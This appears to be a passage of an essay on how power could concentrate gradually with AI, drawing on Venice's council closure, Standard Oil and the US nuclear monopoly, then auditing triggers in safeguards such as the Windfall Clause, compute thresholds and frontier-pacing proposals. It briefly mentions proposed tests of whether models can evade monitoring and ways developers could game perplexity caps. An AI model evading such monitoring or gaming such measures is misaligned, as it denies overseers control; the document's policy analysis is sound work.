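Trade had opened up Venetian politics. Under a contract called a *colleganza*, an investor supplied money or goods and a travelling merchant took a share of the profit, so even people without capital could get rich. Newly wealthy families then won seats on the council. Between the 1260s and the 1290s, 47 of the 162 families that started with seats lost them all, while 50 new families came to hold 13% of the seats. Even the Falier family, which had supplied two of the city's rulers, fell from sixth place to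 seventeenth.

Wealthy families proposed four motions to secure their seats between 1286 and 1296, and the Great Council rejected them all. On 28 February 1297 it accepted another, which let anyone who had sat in the previous four years return with the support of only 12 members of the Council of Forty, which older families controlled. Outsiders faced much higher barriers, which the Great Council raised in 1298, 1300 and 1307. From 1310 a newcomer needed the support of 30 of the Forty and two-thirds of the Great Council. In 1319 the Great Council stopped electing new members, and in 1323 it restricted seats to men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat there.

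Some Venetians fought back. In 1300 a popular commoner named Boccono entered the council chamber with 11 associates while an armed crowd waited outside, but someone had overheard the plot and the authorities hanged all 12 that night. A larger uprising failed in June 1310 after a defector revealed it and a storm disrupted communication between its two groups. Puga and Trefler treat both as reactions to the closure, though other historians blame personal grievances or rivalry between clans.

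The council responded with both force and favours. Within a month of the 1310 uprising it had set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels. The Ten did not answer to the Great Council, and by 1319 they had their own police force. Between 1297 and 1310 the Great Council also admitted many potential opponents, and by 1323 it had grown from about 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none just before the closure. Someone counting only seats would have concluded that Venetian politics was becoming more open.

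Puga and Trefler explain the timing with a model. Let P<sub>H</sub> be the share of the population on the council and P<sub>M</sub> the share in the middle, who might hope to join it. Council members control the state's forces, so each of them is worth β other people in a fight, where β is greater than 1. A revolt against closing the council succeeds if

βP<sub>H</sub> < P<sub>M</sub>

Suppose β is 3, council members are 10% of the population and people in the middle are 40%. A revolt would succeed, by 40 to 30. If trade gradually raises the members' share to 15% and leaves the middle at 40%, the same revolt would fail, by 45 to 40. A steady rise in the members' share is enough to change the outcome, without any jump in wealth or growth.

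Closing trade as well would harm everyone outside the council, including the poor. In the model, council members must then make up at least 1/(1 + β) of the population, or 25% in this example, so they admit some of the newly rich before restricting trade. The percentages are only illustrative, since 950 men were perhaps 1% of the city, but the order of events in Venice matches the model well.

The restrictions on trade followed almost immediately. During the 1320s the state took over the galley convoys that carried the most valuable goods, and only nobles could bid to operate them. A 1324 law also barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241–61 and 27% of those from 1310–23, but in only one of the 34 from 1324–42. The drop also appears in the records of a single notary who worked throughout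 the change, so it probably doesn't come from differences between notaries. Commoners could still trade on less profitable routes.

The closure lasted, and the nobility governed until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797, nearly five centuries after the first closure law. But fewer and fewer nobles controlled the galleys. In the late fourteenth century, two-thirds of noble families took part in the galley trade. By 1445–52, the family of the noble who leased a galley held 56% of its shares on average.

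Venice clearly meets Stead and Hobbs's criteria for acquiring and entrenching power, except that no AI was involved. It is less clear whether the nobles disempowered a majority, because most Venetians had never had a realistic chance of a council seat, and the main losers were rising merchants.

### Standard Oil, 1870 to 1911

When John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, it had less than 4% of American oil refining and more than 250 independent competitors, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. By 1879 it had about 90% (Pusey, *Supreme Court Orders Standard Oil Breakup*, 2026). The company bought rivals, made secret partnerships and obtained rebates from railways. It also drove smaller refineries with less money out of business (Supreme Court Historical Society, *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*, 2025).

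This case is the best match for smooth growth at a normal modern pace. The American economy grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1913, slightly slower than the 4.2% of the previous half-century. A company went from a minor position to near-monopoly in nine years, and its rise would not have been visible in national output figures.

Undoing the monopoly took much longer. Congress passed the Sherman Act against such combinations in 1890, and in 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil to dissolve. The Saturday Evening Post's *Doing the Job Congress Wouldn’t Do* reports that the order made little difference because the company operated in several states. The federal government brought charges in 1906 and won after a 15-month trial, according to ABA Journal's *May 15 1911 Supreme Court orders Standard Oil breakup*. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in May 1911, 32 years after Standard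 Oil reached a 90% share.

Competition had already weakened Standard Oil before the court broke it up. New oil fields, new companies such as Texaco and Gulf, and the repeal of a protective tariff in 1909 had cut its share of refining to less than 70% by 1911, according to Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. This supports sceptics who expect rivals to weaken any dominant AI company. But Standard Oil's rivals took three decades to gain about 20 percentage points, and a 70% share would still make a market highly concentrated by today's standards.

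The break-up reduced the company's control of the market, but it also made the owners richer. The court separated the parent company from 33 affiliates. Shareholders received stock in the separate companies, and Rockefeller's wealth tripled.

Even at its peak, Standard Oil had much narrower power than a government. It could ruin a refinery, but it couldn't stop Congress from passing a law against it or prosecutors from taking it to court.

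### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States gained a monopoly on the atomic bomb almost overnight in 1945 and kept it until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union needed those four years even though it had spies in the American bomb project. The lead came without an economic boom, since American output fell as wartime production ended and was lower in 1949 than in 1945. The United States still had by far the world's largest economy, with 27% of world output in 1950 against the Soviet Union's 10%.

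The United States' early lead in atomic weapons did not give it world domination, which suggests that a sudden lead in weapons is not enough. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time that the United States should threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control of atomic weapons. American leaders proposed a plan for such control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman responded with an airlift of food and coal.

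One reason was that the arsenal was small. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and each took 39 men more than two days to put together. The air force had about 30 bombers that could carry them. In 1949 a military committee estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

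Conquest would also have required an occupying army, which Americans did not want to supply. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere protested because the army was not sending them home quickly enough. Truman answered to voters, and he saw the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and thought he should use it only as a last resort.

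The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a large, sudden lead does not automatically give a country control over others. It is weaker evidence that future leads would be harmless, because the outcome could have been worse with more bombs, a longer monopoly or a different president.

### When new technology or trade spread power

Venetian trade later enriched an oligarchy, but before 1297 it weakened the city's ruler, the doge. Signing a ruler's documents was a mark of status, and the number of signatories rose from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982 as more merchants got rich. They used their money to press for limits on his power. By 1032 they had ended what amounted to hereditary rule, and in 1172 the city established its parliament.

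Puga and Trefler cite similar findings by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that the political effect of Atlantic trade depended on the institutions already in place. Where a king already faced serious limits in 1500, the trade enriched merchants who then pushed for stronger limits, as in England's civil war and the revolution of 1688. English output grew by only about 0.4% a year in the first half of the seventeenth century and 0.8% in the second, so power can spread during ordinary growth too.

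Printing also weakened a monopoly on information. Within about 50 years of the first printed Bibles, printers were at work in more than 200 European towns, and the Catholic Church could not stop them from selling Martin Luther's pamphlets. Railways helped less directly, by making possible the mass armies that gave governments a reason to extend the vote.

A printer needed only one press, and a merchant could trade with someone else's money, so neither needed permission from a single supplier. Open-weight models are like printing presses in this respect, but the chips they run on are more like the Venetian state galleys, because a few organisations decide who gets them.

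### What the comparison supports

| Case | Growth at the time | Years taken | Kind of power | What resisted it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1760–1870 | 1.2% to 2.1% a year | 110 | Economic and military, over other countries | China, Indian rebels, rival powers | Copying abroad, then world wars and independence movements |
| Venice, 1297–1323 | About 0.3% a year in western Europe | 26 | Political, then economic, over other Venetians | Revolts in 1300 and 1310 | Napoleon, in 1797 |
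| Standard Oil, 1870–1911 | 3.9% a year | 9 | Economic, in one industry | Rivals, state courts, Congress | New competitors and the Supreme Court |
| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Output fell | Almost immediate | Military, never turned into world rule | Soviet army, small arsenal, American opinion | Soviet bomb |
| English overseas trade, 1600–1700 | 0.4% to 0.8% a year | About 90 | Spread from the king to Parliament and merchants | Charles I and James II | Parliament kept its gains |

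Standard Oil and Venice are the clearest examples of great shifts in power during ordinary growth. Standard Oil rose while American growth was slightly below its earlier trend. There are no good growth figures for Venice, but Maddison estimates western Europe's long-run growth at 0.29% a year between 1000 and 1500, which makes a boom unlikely.

Britain's growth was slow by modern standards, but it roughly quadrupled within a hundred years, from only 0.49% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century. If American growth quadrupled from 2%, it would reach 8%, far outside the smooth-growth scenario. British history shows that a country can gain enormous power without fast growth, but not that it can do so without growth speeding up. Better evidence for that comes from the European conquests before 1700, when world output was still on its old trend.

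No large economy has ever grown by 30% a year for long. Every past concentration of power therefore happened without explosive growth, and so did every case in which power spread. We can use this record to refute the claim that explosive growth is necessary for power to concentrate, but not to tell whether such growth would make concentration more likely, because the record includes no cases of explosive growth to compare with.

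The cases also cannot provide a probability for AI. Three successes and one failure do not mean a 75% chance, because the cases are not a random sample. Estimating a real rate would require following hundreds of leading firms, ruling groups and weapons from the start of their leads. Even then, colonial conquest would be hard to classify, because disease, slavery, local wars and deliberate cruelty all helped European empires. Crediting ships or factories with the whole result would exaggerate the role of technology.

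Perhaps the largest difference is that AI could let the powerful rely on fewer people. A Venetian galley carried a crew of more than 150, Britain needed Indian soldiers, and Standard Oil needed refinery workers. These people could refuse to cooperate, which limited what their rulers and employers could do. If AI removes much of that dependence, power could become more concentrated and last longer than it did in past cases. If it doesn't, the danger may be smaller than those cases suggest, because most countries now have wider voting rights than medieval Venice and stronger competition law than America had in 1870.

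The historical cases are more useful for showing what to measure in AI today than for forecasting what will happen. The rate at which established families lost their place in the Great Council fell from 1.2% a year before the closure to 0.14% after it. Half of them would have lost their seats in about 57 years at the earlier rate, compared with nearly 500 at the later one. An analyst could calculate the same rate for the largest owners of AI compute, the main suppliers of AI to governments and the biggest political donors. If the same five companies still own the most AI compute in 2040, that will be stronger evidence of closure than their combined share of it.

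## How to find the safeguards that wait for a sudden jump

Many proposed safeguards do nothing until a stated condition (the trigger) is met, such as a company's profits passing a set share of world output. If power shifts a little every year, a safeguard with a badly chosen trigger may never take effect.

### How to run the test

Start by writing down the trigger exactly, with its units and the name of whoever takes the reading. Then decide which class it belongs to:

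- A rate trigger fires when something changes fast enough, for example when the economy grows by more than 10% in a year.
- A level trigger fires when something passes a fixed mark, for example when the labour share falls below 45%.
- An event trigger fires when something particular happens, for example when a company announces that it has built a certain kind of AI.

The next step is to work out the value of the trigger's measure in each year of smooth growth. In the invented democracy, the labour share falls steadily from 54% in 2027 to 42% in 2045. A trigger that needs it to fall by more than one point in a year would never fire, because it falls by only about 0.7 points a year. A trigger set at a labour share of 45% would fire in 2040, a year after parliament extended the suppliers' contracts by 15 years. A trigger set at 48% would fire in 2036, leaving three years to act before the extension.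 An event trigger such as mass layoffs would never fire, because companies there stop replacing people who leave instead of laying people off.

Rate triggers can work during smooth growth if they measure something other than the economy. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, going back to 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A rate trigger on perplexity could have fired this year, while one on American productivity growth would have measured 2.1%.

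The last check is whether the trigger measures how concentrated power is. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't, because it gives the same result whether one company owns the model or fifty do.

### Profits as a trigger

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of that output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

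World output is now roughly $125 trillion a year, so payments would start at an annual profit of about $125 billion. OpenAI makes no profit, and even its revenue is less than a third of that threshold. Nvidia would already be over it, since its latest quarterly profit is equivalent to $261 billion a year, or 0.21% of world output. Under the clause, Nvidia would owe 1% of the $136 billion above the threshold, which is $1.4 billion, or about 0.5% of its profit.

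The clause therefore takes effect at a set level of profit, which a company can reach without an economic boom, but payments stay tiny until a single company earns $1.25 trillion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments to show that signatories were committed and to test the arrangement. They define a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Nvidia's results suggest that a company can pass the first profit threshold while the economy grows normally.

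Because profits are measured against world output, 3% annual growth would raise the threshold to about $226 billion after 20 years. Ten companies earning $120 billion each would owe nothing, while one company earning $1.2 trillion would owe about $11 billion. That difference makes sense if the worry is one very large company, but the same few investors could own large parts of all ten.

Profit is also a poor measure of control. A company that spends heavily enough on research and new capacity may report no profit, however much of the market it holds. The clause would share out income, which could help people who lose their jobs, but a company that paid in full would still keep its models, its customers and its influence over government.

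### Promises that depend on AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with suitable values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

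This event trigger depends on a forecast made by the company that would have to stop competing. Several laboratories are now so close together that each can reasonably say no rival has pulled ahead. If progress is gradual, the charter's promise could easily lapse this way without anyone breaking it.

Keeping the promise might not spread power either. The promise addresses the danger of a race in which developers neglect safety. If OpenAI used all its computing capacity to help Anthropic, the two would together have 47% of the compute used by the five American developers that Epoch AI counts. The concentration index among those five would rise by 1,064 points, from about 2,220 to nearly 3,300.

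The AGI terms in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, changed several times. At first Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, which replaced judgement with a numerical threshold. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

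The new terms pass the test for smooth growth because they depend on a calendar date, which always arrives. But the contract only governed how two companies would divide money and technology. Its history is more useful as a warning that people with billions of dollars at stake will want to rewrite a vague AGI trigger before anyone has to apply it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for dominance would sabotage the project, with covert cyberattacks at first and attacks on data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

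Foreign intelligence services have to recognise the event that triggers the safeguard. Suppose a country would attack if its rival's AI capacity suddenly doubled. Growth of 10% a quarter would also double capacity, in about 22 months, but no single quarter's increase seems large enough to justify a war. Total AI computing capacity has grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, mostly through what looks like ordinary commercial investment.

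Threats of sabotage also protect states only from each other. A foreign government has little reason to attack a data centre to stop its owner from gaining power over fellow citizens. If the United States and China both replaced their police and officials with AI at the same pace, deterrence could hold perfectly without protecting the people in either country.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws usually define which AI models they regulate by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the California and New York laws, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). The two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

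Compute thresholds apply at a fixed level, so developers can cross them during ordinary growth. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it used to catch.

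This has already started to happen. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there adds that the very strongest models may still be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

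Anthropic supported the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 as a starting point and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This matters because a rule that costs small companies a much larger share of their revenue can itself concentrate a market. A $5 million compliance bill is about 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Exempting companies below a revenue floor should prevent most of this, although Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute how much such exemptions help.

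Lowering the threshold would still not make these laws safeguards against concentrated power. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. None of the seven steps in the invented democracy would meet that definition.

The EU's Act comes a little closer. It lets the European Commission place a model in the strictest category partly because of the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access. This is a level trigger based on how widely a model is used. But the resulting duties, such as testing the model, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents, don't limit how much of the market or of the government's work one supplier can take over.

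### Capability thresholds at the laboratories

AI laboratories' own policies set thresholds for what a model can do, so the thresholds still work as algorithms improve. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or improve AI itself. Evaluators compare each model with a fixed standard, so the response is the same whether models reach it in ten small steps or a single leap.

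The framework's highest threshold for self-improvement also has a rate trigger, which covers AI that can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. OpenAI's perplexity figures measure something different, but their recent speed-up suggests that such a trigger could fire while the economy grows normally.

However, the policies are mostly about hazards. The category closest to political power is persuasion, and laboratories have treated it inconsistently. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation later that year. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in June 2026 cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).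 Alongside the tests, Anthropic proposed wage insurance and capital accounts, which could soften automation's effects on household incomes. The tests would not record who controls the models.

Some proposals don't specify what would trigger their safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a regulatory framework that OpenAI published in June and found that its threshold definitions and measurement methods were far less developed than its plans for preemption, under which federal rules would override state ones. Until somebody fills in those details, the test for smooth growth will be inconclusive.

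### The November 2026 proposals to slow AI

In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on how fast AI advances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier AI generally. He opposes a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that developers can build it safely.

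The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a new model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. Gradual progress could avoid this limit because of the word "significantly". If each model were 5% better than the last, a developer could argue that none was significantly more capable, although 20 such steps would make the final model 2.7 times as good as the first.

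Anthropic has adopted a stricter trigger but a much shorter wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, however small the improvement. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

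Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

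A waiting period might spread power slightly. Under Anthropic's wording, a company whose new model only catches up with the frontier would not have to wait, so followers would gain on the leader. But the leader could still use its new model for anything except capabilities research. For example, it could lobby with the model or sell it to governments.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for a series of limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). But OpenAI's proposal does not specify where that limit is, who would check it or what would happen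 to a company that broke it.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal to share such data but objected that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) show why this omission matters. "Loss" is another way of expressing perplexity, and the capability scores are from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI.

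| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | About 0.902 to 0.904 | 127, 142.5 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Such a limit would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

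Developers could also game the measure. Perplexity becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that appears in the test text, so an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would look useless, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They also worry that unused discoveries would accumulate under the cap, so a company that broke the agreement could improve very quickly. The safeguard would then have helped to create a sudden jump. They still support a cap if a reasonable third party judges it, because it would give people more time and others could improve the cap later.

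Kaplan would add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These would make the limits much harder to avoid by accident, but the limits still wouldn't address who holds power. A cap could help competition by letting trailing developers catch up with the leader, but it could also shift the advantage to whoever owns the most compute. If every laboratory's best model were equally good, a laboratory that could run ten times as many copies could still do far more.

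### Results of the audit

| Safeguard | Trigger | Class | Reading under smooth growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company's profits pass 0.1% of world output | Level | Nothing for OpenAI; Nvidia would be at 0.21% | Can fire, but pays very little and leaves control alone |
| OpenAI charter | A rival comes close to AGI first | Event | Probably nothing while laboratories stay close together | Waits for a clear leader |
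| Microsoft contract, October 2025 terms | Experts verify AGI | Event | Nothing until OpenAI declares AGI | Replaced by a fixed date for payments |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival state bids openly for dominance | Event | No single year stands out | Waits for a jump |
| EU AI Act | Training uses 10²⁵ FLOP, or the model has wide reach | Level | Fires as models grow or spread | Works for hazards, barely touches power |
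| SB 53 | Training uses 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Level | Misses most of this year's Claude models | Needs regular updating, ignores power |
| Laboratories' capability thresholds | A model can do something dangerous | Mostly level | Fires after enough small steps | Works for hazards, mostly ignores power |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new model is significantly more capable | Event | Depends on the size of each step | May miss a series of small steps |
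| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model advances the frontier | Event | Fires at every advance | Works, but buys little time |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Perplexity or another measure passes an agreed mark | Level | Would fire once someone sets the mark | Unfinished, ignores power |

Only the OpenAI charter and threatened sabotage clearly depend on somebody pulling ahead or making an obvious bid for dominance. More often, a trigger activates on time, but for a different danger. A government could adopt every level trigger in the table and still lose control of its suppliers, as the invented democracy did.

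### When it makes sense to wait for a trigger

Waiting avoids spending heavily on dangers that may never arrive. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that a danger will appear within 20 years and do $5 trillion of damage unless the precaution is in place. Acting from the start costs $200 billion over the 20 years. Waiting for a reliable trigger that fires after ten years costs $100 billion if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, so the average cost is $10 billion.

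An unreliable trigger can still be worthwhile. In this example, waiting is cheaper on average as long as the trigger misses fewer than about 39% of the real dangers. A trigger based on economic growth would miss all of them if growth stayed smooth, and the expected loss would be $500 billion. The calculation also assumes that money can measure the damage, which is doubtful when a country loses its ability to change its government.

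Setting a trigger early can also secure agreement that would be impossible later. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488 billion a year under the Windfall Clause. For a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning that much, they estimate that signing would have an expected cost of about $649 million in present value. The same assumptions seem to give a figure nearer $1 billion, which is still modest for a large company. American courts generally judge directors' decisions by what the directors could expect at the time, so they could defend signing. A company already earning $5 trillion would have a strong reason to refuse, and probably enough political influence to get away with it.

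This defence is convincing when the trigger measures the danger itself and fires while people can still respond. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons comes fairly close to this, since evaluators can do it before release, when the developer can still hold the model back. The defence is much less convincing for power over institutions, because the people who must respond may be losing the means to do so while they wait. It also fails when the company that stands to lose money decides whether the trigger has fired, as with OpenAI's charter.

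A high threshold for action is easiest to justify when the action is sabotage, because a false alarm could start a war. Lowering the threshold to catch gradual gains would mean threatening to bomb data centres over ordinary commercial investment.

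## How to find the safeguards that weaken under gradual change

Courts, competition authorities and companies' own rules apply all the time, without needing a trigger. But someone could get past them in many small steps, and whether that works depends largely on what a reviewer compares each step with. Suppose a court strikes down any law that removes more than a tenth of the remaining checks on the government. Ten laws that each remove 8% of the remaining checks would all survive, and together they would leave only 43% of the original checks. If the court instead measured the total loss since the original constitution, it would strike down the second law.

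### Do people notice slow change?

The best-known experiment on how gradual change weakens safeguards is no longer reliable. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) showed people photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject someone else's estimate of its value. Reviewers earned 4% of every estimate they approved. Each estimate had a one in ten chance of being checked, and reviewers lost $5 if they had approved one that was more than 10% off.

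One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. Among the 76 people in the experiment, the gradual group approved 52% of the $14 estimates and the abrupt group approved 24%. In a second experiment with 74 people, the gradual group approved 43% and the abrupt group 12%.

Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one of the paper's studies, and it did not confirm the original result. He said in 2025 that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and had never had access to the raw data. The numbers above should therefore carry almost no weight.

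But research on people who commit corruption, rather than judge it, suggests that big abuses don't always grow out of small ones. Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, ran four experiments and found severe corruption more likely when people could commit it straight away than when they had started with something minor. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the game they used. Players could treat an official to a banquet, which won them an advantage in a quarter of later bidding rounds, and then to a holiday, which won them an advantage in all of them. Or they could go straight to the holiday at the same total cost.

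Tweets about the weather provide better evidence on observers. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 2.18 billion American tweets from 2014 to 2016 and compared each county's weekly temperatures with its averages for the same weeks in 1981–1990. People tweeted more about unusual weather, but after about five years of the same unusual temperatures they stopped remarking on them. Their sense of what was normal seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier. Even after they stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, their tweets about other subjects stayed gloomier during them, so they had not gotten used to them.

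If people judged politics this way, they would miss most of a slow change. In the invented democracy, someone who always compared labour's share of income with its level five years earlier would never see a fall of more than about 3.3 points, though the full fall is 12 points. But politics may well differ from weather, because statistics offices keep the old figures and opposition parties have a strong reason to quote them.

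### Constitutional checks

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes how elected leaders who want more power weaken the checks on them one at a time, through legal channels and with some kind of democratic mandate. Such leaders now seldom suspend the constitution outright. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. A 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 constitutional judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

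Many opponents objected to these steps, but Bermeo explains why such objections tend to fail. Electoral boundaries and voter registration are too dull to draw street protests. Judges and journalists will fight for their own institutions, but the government can dismiss them as special interests, so each group fights alone. It is also hard to prove that a law has a bad purpose, because established democracies often change their election and media laws.

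The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele made a similar argument about Hungary. Its government could defend almost any new rule by pointing to a respectable democracy with the same one. The usual checklists of good government cover rules one by one, so they can miss the effect of combining them. She called the combination a "Frankenstate", after the monster made from ordinary body parts.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in Hungary in 2010, which gave it two-thirds of the seats and the power to rewrite the constitution alone. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 and changed how parliament chose them. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. A new electoral law favoured the largest party, and in 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with 45% of the vote. In 2018 owners friendly to the government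 gave hundreds of media outlets to a single foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review by declaring it a matter of national strategic importance.

One objection succeeded in court. The European Commission challenged the retirement age, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary amended the law, but most of the judges did not return to their old posts, because the government had already filled them. The EU also has a procedure for judging a country's whole pattern of behaviour, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. The procedure stalled because suspending Hungary's voting rights would have required all the other governments to agree, and Poland's had promised to block it.

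In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) score countries on liberal democracy from 0 to 1. Hungary's score fell by 0.451 points between 2009 and the end of 2025, and since 2018 they have classed it as an autocracy that still holds elections. They count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, home to 41% of the world's people, and 18 becoming more democratic. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of those.

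The 44 countries are only those still in decline, so 54% is not the chance that a declining democracy will fail. The count leaves out countries that have already recovered and countries such as Turkey, where the decline ended because a stable autocracy had replaced democracy.

People whose job is to measure small steps can also miss them. Cambodia joined the list only in the 2026 report, although Nord and colleagues now date the start of its decline to 2015. Each year's change was marginal, and the method uses high thresholds to avoid counting noise as a decline.

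Democracy can also weaken through collusion among elites, without the executive necessarily gaining power. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) includes this as one path. It is closer to the invented democracy, where voters have no strongman to vote against.

### Competition law

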